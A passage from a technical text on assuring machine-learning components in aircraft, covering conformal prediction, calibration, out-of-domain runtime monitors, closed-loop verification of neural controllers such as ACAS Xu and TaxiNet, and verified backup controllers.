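An allowance of 2 in 10,000 requires at least 4,999 calibration cases. With that number, the formula gives a rank of (4,999 + 1) × 0.9998 = 4,999, so the half-width of the interval is the largest error in the set. With fewer cases, the rank exceeds the number of errors available, and the interval has to be infinitely wide.

Even 4,999 cases give weaker evidence than they seem to. The 99.98% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, but they install a component calibrated on one of them. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, give the distribution of the coverage from one set to another. When the half-width is the largest of *n* errors, the chance that the installed component misses more often than a rate *q* is

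**(1 − *q*)^*n***

For 4,999 cases and a rate of 2 in 10,000, this chance is about 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 15,000 cases, as many as in the failure-free test of sign encounters. Conformal prediction therefore does not reduce the amount of testing that a low failure rate requires.

Pasche and his co-authors propose extrapolating instead. They fit the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for rare extremes, to the largest calibration errors and use it to estimate a value beyond the largest error observed. To be cautious, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for that value. An allowance of 2 in 10,000 could be split into 1 in 10,000 for errors beyond the value and 1 in 10,000 for the chance that the value is too low.

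This gives finite intervals from less data, but the guarantee no longer holds for any sample size. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that it holds only asymptotically and under certain assumptions. Pasche and his co-authors tested the method on river floods, where the largest events may well follow the same pattern as the smaller ones. A vision component is harder because its largest error may be a different kind of mistake, such as mistaking another line on the ground for the end of the runway.

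### Average and conditional guarantees

The 99% is also an average over operating conditions. If 10% of landings are on slippery runways, the intervals could contain the true distance for every dry landing but only 90% of slippery ones, and overall coverage would still be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 100% = 99%. The intervals would then miss the true distance in 10% of slippery landings, where the pilot most needs them, instead of the stated 1%.

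Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual input, but Barber and colleagues restate a proof that this is impossible in any useful sense. A method that guarantees 99% coverage at every input without assumptions about the data must give intervals that are infinitely wide on average at almost every value of a continuous input such as speed. This is because a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden change in the true value exactly at the new input.

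Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 99% coverage in every group of inputs that makes up at least 10% of operation. One simple method is to reduce the overall allowed miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 1% of it. But this makes the intervals much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

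If developers name the groups in advance, they can calibrate for each one separately. With 999 cases each for dry, wet and icy runways, for example, they could get a 99% guarantee in all three. The guarantee still does not extend to conditions they did not list, or to combinations such as ice with a tailwind.

Another option is conformalised quantile regression (CQR), in which the model estimates a lower and an upper limit for each input. The developers then use the calibration cases to widen or narrow all the intervals by the same amount. The intervals can still be wider on ice than on dry ground. If the model has learned the difference well, coverage will be similar on both, but the method guarantees only the average coverage across all conditions.

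### When operation differs from the calibration data

If developers know how often each condition occurs in operation, they can give more weight to calibration cases from conditions that are more common in operation than in the calibration set. Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration cases are landings on slippery runways, but 12% of landings in service are on such runways. Each slippery case then counts as about 12 cases, and each dry one as about 0.9.

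This weighted method also adds an imaginary case with an infinite error and the same weight as the new input. For a slippery landing, the imaginary case makes up 12 / (999 + 12), or about 1.2%, of the total weight. This exceeds the 1% allowance, so the interval is infinitely wide and the component in effect abstains. Ten cases are too few to support a 99% claim about a condition that has become so common.

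*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested this method and 11 others on seven engineering datasets. Each method produced intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. When the test data resembled the training data, the intervals from every conformal method contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset.

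The methods were then tested on conditions absent from the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen and a new type of fault in turbofan engines. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and none was consistently better than the rest. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing once the input left the training range. Gaussian processes, whose intervals can widen away from the data, sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of true values.

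The weighted method's coverage stayed near 95% on the inputs it answered, but it abstained on 85% of all inputs. If it had covered 95% of the other 15%, it would have given a correct finite interval for about 14% of all inputs. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few inputs it answered. Knowing the exact weights did not reduce the abstentions, because they resulted from the small number of relevant calibration cases, as in the runway example.

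Developers also could not have used their own data to choose a better method. Lawal and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between improvements on the original data and improvements in the new conditions. High coverage in an ordinary test is therefore very weak evidence about coverage outside the ODD.

Several recent methods replace the assumption that conditions stay the same with weaker ones. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates classifiers on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the labels the model itself assigns. The guaranteed minimum coverage depends on the classifier's error on the original data and on a measure of how far the images have shifted. The method therefore requires a limit on the shift, and the component gives larger sets of possible labels. *Generalized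 Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the weights and produces a probability distribution instead of an interval.

Online methods widen a component's intervals after the true value has fallen outside them too often. In tests on shifted data from the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that one of these methods restored average coverage but made the answers much less informative. An aircraft could use an online method for braking distance, since it can measure the true distance after each stop. But the method corrects the intervals only after they have failed, and a component that adjusts its own intervals in service is no longer completely frozen.

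### Calibrated classifiers

Most classifiers output a confidence with each label. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual metric is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the two figures in each bin:

**ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share that are right − average confidence|**

Suppose the sign detector labels 600 images with 95% confidence and is right on 540 (90%), and labels 400 with 70% confidence and is right on 300 (75%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. The ECE does not distinguish between the two, although overconfidence is usually worse for safety.

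A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of images contain a sign, a detector that always answers "no sign" with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but never finds a sign. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, illustrate this with a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day, so they also measure sharpness, or how narrow the predictions are.

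Their own model is a regressor that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image and outputs an uncertainty for each position. On 1,261 validation images, the typical predicted standard deviation was about one pixel. The model was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing the predicted standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also warn that calibration measured in this way holds only on images to which the model generalises well. On unfamiliar images, the model may output a low uncertainty for a position that is badly wrong.

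### Abstention

A component can use its stated confidence to decide when not to answer. Testers evaluate this by plotting error rate against acceptance rate. For each confidence threshold, they accept only the test images above it and record the error rate among them. The table gives five points on this curve for an invented detector.

| Images accepted | Acceptance rate | Errors among them | Error rate |
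|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 225 | 2.5% |
| 7,000 | 70% | 70 | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 40 | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 20 | 0.8% |

Rejecting the least confident tenth of images halves the error rate, whereas abstaining at random would leave it at about 5%. The curve is flat below an acceptance rate of 50% because the detector makes the remaining errors with high confidence. No threshold in this range would reduce the error rate to 0.1%, so a developer who needs that rate has to improve the model or add a different check.

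Some papers summarise the curve by the area under it. This is convenient for ranking models, but a developer will use only one threshold, and a model with a smaller area can still make more errors at that threshold.

An abstention is safe only if something else takes over. For the sign detector, the pilot takes over and has to know that the detector is not working. If the component discards the rejected images, it has fewer chances to reach six detections, and testers should count any sign it fails to confirm as missed. Rejecting outputs also makes the function available less often.

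### Out-of-domain detectors as runtime monitors

Because a model can report high confidence on inputs unlike its training data, many designs add a separate runtime monitor called an out-of-domain detector. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those above a threshold. The score may be the distance between the network's internal activations for the input and those for the training data, as in surprise adequacy. *SmOOD* (2022) instead examines how sensitive the outputs of aircraft-performance regressors are to small changes in the input.

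Researchers usually test such a detector by measuring how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The objection to this test is that a monitor improves safety only by catching the model's errors. An unfamiliar image that the model labels correctly does no harm, while many errors occur on images that look familiar.

Suppose a test set has 9,500 familiar images and 500 unfamiliar ones. The model makes 300 errors on the familiar images and 40 on the unfamiliar ones. Two monitors each reject 950 images.

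| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images rejected | 475 of 500 (95%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Familiar images rejected | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 700 of 9,500 (7%) |
| Model errors caught | 53 of 340 (16%) | 235 of 340 (69%) |
| Error rate on accepted images | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Monitor A is far better than Monitor B at detecting unfamiliar images, but it barely reduces the 3.4% error rate obtained without a monitor. Monitor B reduces it much more because it rejects the familiar images that are difficult for the model.

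The COVID-19 study found a similar problem with tests that compare a whole batch of new data with the old. Two standard tests detected a shift on every prediction task. Yet the coverage of the conformal predictions, which was meant to be 90%, ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks, and the tests could not distinguish tasks with low coverage from those with high coverage. The study used tabular data rather than camera images, but a crew would have little use for an alarm that responds the same way to harmless and disastrous changes.

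Supporters of out-of-domain detection can reply that a correct answer outside the ODD is partly luck. The developers' measured error rate does not apply there, so the component should reject the input even if the model is right. This is a good reason to have such a monitor, but it supports a different claim, that the component operates only where its test results apply. The score is evidence for that claim only if the unfamiliar test images resemble what the aircraft might encounter. A sign with flickering lamps, for example, may be harder to reject than a photograph of an animal.

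For a claim about the failure rate, the relevant formula is

**P(undetected error) = P(model error) × P(monitor accepts the output, given a model error)**

The last factor is hard to measure when the model rarely makes errors. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of errors, testers need about 300 independent model errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the component without the monitor fails in 2 of every 10,000 encounters, testers would need to run about 1.5 million encounters to collect 300 errors.

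### Checking the output

Some monitors check directly for wrong outputs. Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their monitor calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four runway corners reported by the network. It then calculates where the corners should appear in the image, and rejects the result if the differences from the reported corners are too large relative to the stated uncertainties.

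In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the monitor can detect the mistake without knowing the true position. They then introduced a 184-metre error into the outputs for all the validation images, and the monitor's measure clearly separated these from the normal outputs.

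This is better evidence than a score on unfamiliar images because it concerns the model's errors, although those errors were artificial and all of one kind. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check can miss strongly correlated errors in the four corners, because the corners may then fit together perfectly and still be wrong. This could happen if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. When a controller steers by such estimates, as in the taxiing example in *SAVER* (2024), an undetected error also changes the images that follow.

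A monitor can catch every error if developers can list the errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance tables. They ran each network on every entry in the table it replaces. The networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of entries, and a small second table stores the correct advice for the rest. The component checks this second table first and uses the network only if the table has no matching entry. Together, the network and second table take up almost a thousand times less space than the full table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

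The guarantee covers only the points in the table. An aircraft's actual distance and angle will nearly always lie between those points, where the network could give different advice. An earlier version of the method covered the values in between by verifying the network's advice over whole boxes of inputs, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Developers could also round each input to the nearest point in the table, but they would then have to show that the advice for that point is safe at the aircraft's actual position.

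## Neural controllers and the closed loop

A network can match its reference table on nearly every entry and still steer an aircraft badly, because its outputs help determine its next inputs. The error per output, which is a suitable measure for classifiers and regressors, therefore gives little information about how well a controller performs. Its developers need to know whether errors shrink or accumulate over time.

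### How errors die out or build up

Suppose a controller keeps an aircraft on a centreline, and *x* is the aircraft's distance from the line in metres. At each step, the controller removes part of the deviation but adds an error *e* of at most 0.1 metres:

**x(next) = a · x + e, with |e| ≤ 0.1**

If the controller removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, *a* is 0.8. An error of 0.1 metres then shrinks to 0.08 after one step and 0.064 after two. In the worst case, the controller makes the largest possible error, 0.1 metres, in the same direction at every step. What remains of these errors adds up to at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 metres, so an aircraft that starts on the line never strays further than that from it.

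If the controller removes only 2% of the deviation, *a* is 0.98 and the limit is 0.1 / (1 − 0.98) = 5 metres. The error per step is the same as before, but the aircraft can end up ten times as far from the line. If *a* is 1 or more, there is no limit.

The aircraft's deviation from the line also depends on the pattern of the controller's errors. With *a* = 0.98, a constant error of +0.1 pushes the aircraft towards a deviation of 5 metres, while an error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 leaves it about 0.05 metres from the line. The mean absolute error is 0.1 in both cases.

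### Criteria that replace accuracy

Engineers judge a controller by the behaviour of the whole loop, using four main criteria.

- **Stability.** After a small disturbance, the state stays near its target and returns to it. If errors never stop, developers can only ask for a return to a band around the target, such as the 0.5 metres above.
- **Staying inside a safe set.** The state never enters a forbidden region. For example, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.
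- **Reaching a goal in time.** The state enters a target region before a deadline.
- **Constraint violations per hour.** Testers count how often the system breaks a limit in simulated or real operation.

A controller can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A parked aircraft never leaves the taxiway but never reaches the gate, and a stable controller may let the aircraft leave the taxiway before bringing it back to the centreline. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore combine two criteria in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They call a system safe if every possible trajectory enters the goal region at some step and none reaches an unsafe state.

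Violations per hour is the only one of the four measures that developers can compare directly with a safety objective. The rule of three applies to it too. Testers should count episodes rather than controller steps, because an aircraft that spends ten seconds off the taxiway has left it once, even if the controller ran a hundred times in those ten seconds.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the loop instead of one simulated run.

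1. The developers choose a set of starting states, such as all deviations of up to 1 metre.
2. A network verifier bounds the actions that the network can output anywhere in the set.
3. The developers apply these actions and every permitted disturbance to the equations of the aircraft's motion. The result is a set that contains every possible next state.
4. They repeat the calculation from the new set until they have covered the period they want.

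If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. In the example with *a* = 0.8, the limit shrinks from 1 metre to 0.9 and then 0.82. The set after one step lies inside the starting set, so the proof also holds for all later times.

The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones. Suppose the method bounds the deviation between −1 and 1 and, separately, the correction between −0.2 and 0.2. With the error of 0.1, the calculated range for the next deviation is −1.3 to 1.3. This calculation ignores the fact that the correction always points back towards the line. After ten steps the calculated limit is 8.8 metres, while the true limit is 0.55 metres. Methods that analyse several steps together keep this information but need much more computation.

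Developers can also work backwards from the unsafe states, calculating which states could lead to them one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. If none of these states is a permitted starting state, the system is safe.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. For a target at *x* = 0, a continuous function *V* has to satisfy three conditions throughout a region that the state cannot leave:

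**V(0) = 0; V(x) > 0 for every other x; V(x(next)) ≤ c · V(x) for some c below 1**

Because *V* shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, the state must approach the target. This proves stability for unlimited time without computing any trajectory. If *a* is 0.8 and there are no errors, *V* = *x*² works with *c* = 0.64. With errors of up to 0.1, *V* is certain to fall only while the deviation exceeds 0.5 metres, so the proof is that the state returns to within 0.5 metres of the target.

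A barrier certificate proves that the state stays inside a safe set. It is a function *B* with these properties:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*x*(next)) ≤ 0 too, whatever the disturbance.

Suppose the aircraft starts within 0.6 metres of the line and is unsafe beyond 1 metre. The function *B* = |*x*| − 0.6 meets all three conditions when *a* is 0.8, because a deviation of 0.6 becomes at most 0.58. When *a* is 0.98, the same deviation can grow to 0.688, so the third condition fails. No other function would work, because the errors can carry the aircraft beyond 1 metre.

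| Method | What it proves | For how long | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The state avoids unsafe regions, reaches a goal, or both | Usually a fixed number of steps | Later behaviour |
| Lyapunov function | The state returns to its target or to a band around it | Unlimited | Whether it crosses an unsafe region on the way |
| Barrier certificate | The state never enters an unsafe region | Unlimited | Whether it ever reaches the goal |

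Finding *V* or *B* is the hard part. Developers can train a second network to serve as the function, but they must then prove the conditions at every state in the region, since a check at sampled states could miss a violation. All three methods also depend on the equations of motion, so a proof based on equations for a dry taxiway does not apply to an icy one.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to networks

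ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, is a test case for how well proofs about a network carry over to the closed loop. Once a second it either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a table that scores these five options at 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and previous advice. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics would need something below about 120 megabytes.

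Julian and colleagues' first network needed only 2.4 megabytes and gave different advice from the table at 2.02% of the points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. The researchers attribute the network's lower risk, despite its errors, to its smoother behaviour between the table's points.

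It was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until loss of vertical separation. The first version had about 25% more near collisions than an updated table. After two changes to the training data, the rate fell to slightly below the table's. The error per table entry would have been a poor predictor of these rates, because it does not distinguish a harmless disagreement from one that leads to a collision.

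### What Reluplex proved

Simulations cannot rule out wrong advice between the simulated points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a verifier and applied it to ten properties of the 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Some properties concerned nearly all the networks and others only one, so there were 171 checks in total.

The verifier proved the property in 130 checks, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, it proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever reports "clear of conflict" under specified conditions with the intruder directly ahead. It also proved for a single network, after more than five hours, that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

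Of the 36 violations, 35 were of the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers judged these acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

Each of these properties concerns a single output. *Reluplex* acknowledges this and mentions, as a possible next step, proving that following the advice avoids collisions.

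### The closed-loop analysis

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted that proof under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The real system would face harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

They worked backwards from near collisions and simplified the problem by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

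1. They divided all near collisions into about 1.27 million small sets of states.
2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and kept only the states in which the advice would have led to the near collision.
4. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to give advice.

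If no states were left for any set, the rounded system was safe. If a path led back to the start, they replayed it with the original networks, without rounding. This usually produced a real near collision in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the intruder is chasing the aircraft, which is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then advises a turn back into that path, causing a near collision that would not have happened otherwise. In another, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The network's input therefore changes sharply while the physical situation barely changes, and Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause.

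They proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision with the original networks. Their proof applies only to the rounded system, and they checked for collisions only once a second. However, a developer could install the rounding step on the aircraft, so that the installed system matched the analysed one.

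Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft also change their vertical separation. In the few near collisions they found, the aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second.

These findings are consistent with the collision rates that Julian and colleagues measured, because a system can reduce the average risk and still cause particular collisions. Bak and Tran's encounters do not give a collision rate, because nobody has weighted them by how often they occur in operation. A regulator would need to know both the collision rate and the conditions in which the system increases the risk.

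### Why correct single steps were not enough

A property might require the system to always advise a turn when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead. A controller that alternates between a strong left turn and a strong right turn every second satisfies this property, but the aircraft's heading only swings by 3 degrees one way and back, so it flies almost straight into the intruder. The property also doesn't cover whether there is enough time to turn. In an encounter from Bak and Tran, a slow aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range and still does not escape.

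In principle, single-step properties could prove safety. The third condition of a barrier certificate *B* concerns only one step, but together with the other two it rules out unsafe states at every later step. The Reluplex properties had no such connection to the unsafe states. They described advice that seemed sensible to experts, but nobody had shown that sensible advice at each moment keeps the aircraft apart. They are still useful for finding faults in a network before the more demanding closed-loop analysis.

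### TaxiNet: a camera in the loop

ACAS Xu receives a few numbers, whereas many controllers depend on a camera. One example is TaxiNet, a Boeing research network. Researchers using Tiny TaxiNet, the smaller version described earlier, combine its two estimates in a simple formula:

**steering angle = −0.74 × distance from the centreline − 0.44 × heading error**

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft always stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The regression network's mean error cannot show whether the aircraft meets this requirement, because a steady bias of 1 metre would shift the path to one side, while alternating errors would largely cancel out.

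The equations of motion are easy to write down, but nobody has an equation for the image a camera will record at each position. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

The 2020 Boeing study ran the complete loop in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time, using full simulated images. This method proves nothing about runs that were not simulated.

*SAVER* started the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline and added random noise to every pixel of the images. A test that required 381 samples showed that the aircraft did not have at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing. Noise is easy to define, but it leaves out changes such as shadows and skid marks.

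In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces images. They trained it on 10,000 simulator pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They connected the generator to the controller, so the combined network had four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They then divided the possible positions and headings into cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach from each one.

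Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to its centre within a few seconds. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how much this leaves out, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. But the training images came from a simulator, so this check cannot show how well the generator represents a real camera.

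They also had to simplify the problem. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the camera and network together and calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A related analysis in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) sorts TaxiNet's estimates into five classes of position and three of heading. The middle position class extends 1.6 metres to each side of the centreline, so this division is too coarse to check Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. Such models can also give overly optimistic results if they treat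 errors at successive steps as independent.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the worst possible estimation errors within a bound and calculates the states from which the aircraft remains safe. The analysis therefore accounts for persistent errors. But if the bound covers 99.7% of errors and the network processes one image a second, about 11 errors an hour fall outside it.

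The proof by Katz and colleagues relies on a generator with two extra inputs that have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which real conditions the proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues trained a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. On a braking task with grey images, their verification procedure classified every starting state as safe or possibly unsafe, whereas an earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. With colour images and the new generator, it classified just over 80% of starting states. On the taxiing task, they tested only how closely the generated images matched held-out images.

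The physical generator is the most useful of these methods for a safety argument, because engineers can compare its ranges with the ODD. They would still have to show that the controller behaves the same way on generated images as on real ones.

### What tools could prove in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for verifying neural controllers together with the machines they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, making them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Most of the proofs covered a few seconds of operation, and none covered more than 40 seconds.

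| Task | Hidden layers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 3 of 64 neurons | 5 s | Two tools proved it; a third managed only a starting range a hundredth as wide |
| Spacecraft limiting its speed before docking | 2 of 256 neurons | 40 s | No tool proved it; one succeeded with half the range of starting speeds |
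| Aircraft limiting its sideways drift and angles | Not stated | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |

One quadrotor proof took 33 seconds and the other almost an hour. In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated sets of states grew too large for a proof. In another task, where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. The only tool to succeed had to shrink the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set.

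Some results depend on the assumed pilot behaviour or controller timing as well as on the network. In a collision-avoidance task, an aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below and has to stay at least 100 feet above it for ten seconds. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved this for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation for one who always chooses the worst. In a pendulum task, three tools proved the requirement for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously and found a violation.

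Training can also make a controller easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. The tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The benchmarks and the overall pattern of results hardly changed from 2025. Developers can reasonably expect a proof when the network is small, the equations of motion are accurate and the range of starting conditions is narrow, but the results give them much less reason to expect one for a whole flight.

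### Reinforcement learning

The docking controller was trained with reinforcement learning, which aviation standards do not yet cover. EASA's proposed Issue 03 adds this technique, but the agency describes the document as technical guidance and as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. EUROCAE's committee is preparing a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, targeted for June 2027. That report will identify where the standard does not fit, so manufacturers will probably have to wait longer for agreed objectives.

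Controllers trained by reinforcement learning are hard to assure mainly because they lack a dataset with known correct answers, which is where assurance for supervised learning starts. The controller produces its own training data by acting in a simulator, and developers specify the behaviour they want through a reward. If they reward a taxiing aircraft's controller only for staying close to the centreline, it can earn the full reward by stopping the aircraft on the line. Reviewers therefore have to examine the reward and the simulator as closely as they would a dataset. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the learning environment among the open problems.

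After training, the frozen network is the same kind of function whichever method produced it, so the same closed-loop criteria and proofs apply. The missing evidence is mainly about how the network was developed, and for small controllers a closed-loop proof could partly make up for it.

### A verified backup controller

Developers can also limit what the network can do instead of verifying it. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the system's state and switches control to a simple, verified backup before the network can cause harm.

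Suppose the taxiing aircraft must stay within 1 metre of the centreline, and the network can change the aircraft's deviation by at most 0.3 metres per step. The backup is the controller with *a* = 0.8. The monitor lets the network steer while the deviation is at most 0.7 metres and otherwise uses the backup. The network can take the aircraft to 1 metre at most, and the backup brings it from there to 0.9 metres or less. The aircraft therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever the network does. The proof doesn't require analysing the network, so it works for a network of any size.

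The monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of the deviation. If the measurement can be wrong by 0.05 metres, the monitor has to switch at 0.65 metres. The measurement should also come from an independent source, such as satellite positioning, because the proof does not hold if the same camera network gives wrong measurements to both the monitor and the controller.

The monitor must also switch early enough. At 30 knots, the aircraft needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry surface. If detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, the aircraft covers another 4.6 metres, so the backup has to take over about 25 metres before an obstacle. If the monitor cannot detect whether the surface is slippery, it has to assume that it is and switch at about 45 metres every time. The system is then safe, but the backup often takes over when the network would have stopped the aircraft safely.

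The network's quality still matters, because every mistake that needs the backup gives the backup a chance to fail:

**Rate of unsafe events = rate of takeovers × probability that the backup fails when needed**

If the network needs the backup once in 100 hours and the limit is one event in 10 million hours, the backup may fail in at most 1 of every 100,000 takeovers. If the network needs it only once in 10,000 hours, the backup may fail in up to 1 of every 1,000. The failure rate used for the backup must reflect the conditions in which takeovers happen, since whatever misleads the network, such as ice, may also make the backup less effective.

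For taxiing, a backup controller seems a better basis for a safety claim than a proof about the camera network, because the aircraft can stop and conventional engineering can establish that the brakes work. The backup would also provide the independent protection that the FAA requires where a failure could be catastrophic. Collision avoidance is harder, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop and flying straight on may be the most dangerous choice. A backup would have to choose a manoeuvre for each encounter, the task that made the original table so large.

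## Explainability as a quality criterion

A backup controller can keep an aircraft safe even if nobody knows why the network went wrong, but developers need to know why in order to correct the fault, and investigators need to know after an accident. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results. Different people need different levels of detail at different times, so EASA sets separate objectives for explanations to those who examine a system and to those who operate it.

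### Explanations for engineers and for operators

Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators want detailed technical explanations and can spend weeks studying them. They look for links between inputs and outputs, bias left over from the training data, and unintended behaviour. EASA expects such explanations for AI systems at every level of autonomy.

It also requires the applicant to provide a way to record the inputs and outputs, in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne. With the recorded images, investigators can run the image of a missed sign through the frozen network again, changing one thing at a time. If the recorder kept only the outputs, investigators would know that the detector missed the sign but not what the camera captured.

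Pilots and air traffic controllers need much shorter explanations. EASA warns that a detailed explanation takes effort to absorb, and accepts that in a time-critical situation an explanation may be useful only afterwards. At top speed, the taxiing aircraft has about 1.2 seconds to spare, which is enough time to hear "no-entry sign ahead" but not to study a map of important pixels. Training before the flight can replace some of the explanation, because pilots who know that low sun affects the detector can interpret a missing alert themselves. If there is more time, EASA wants the crew to have the information before the system acts. For example, a system should tell the crew before it lowers the undercarriage, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies.

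How much explanation an operator needs also depends on the system's authority. If the AI only improves a display, EASA requires nothing beyond existing cockpit rules. It requires extra explanations once the AI suggests decisions, and continues to do so as long as a person can override the system. At the highest level of autonomy there is no end user, so nobody needs an operational explanation. A controller that regulates a pump without supervision may therefore need explanations only for engineers and investigators. EASA also counts confidence figures and checks on the ODD as part of explainability, but in such a controller a runtime monitor would act on them rather than a person.

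### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

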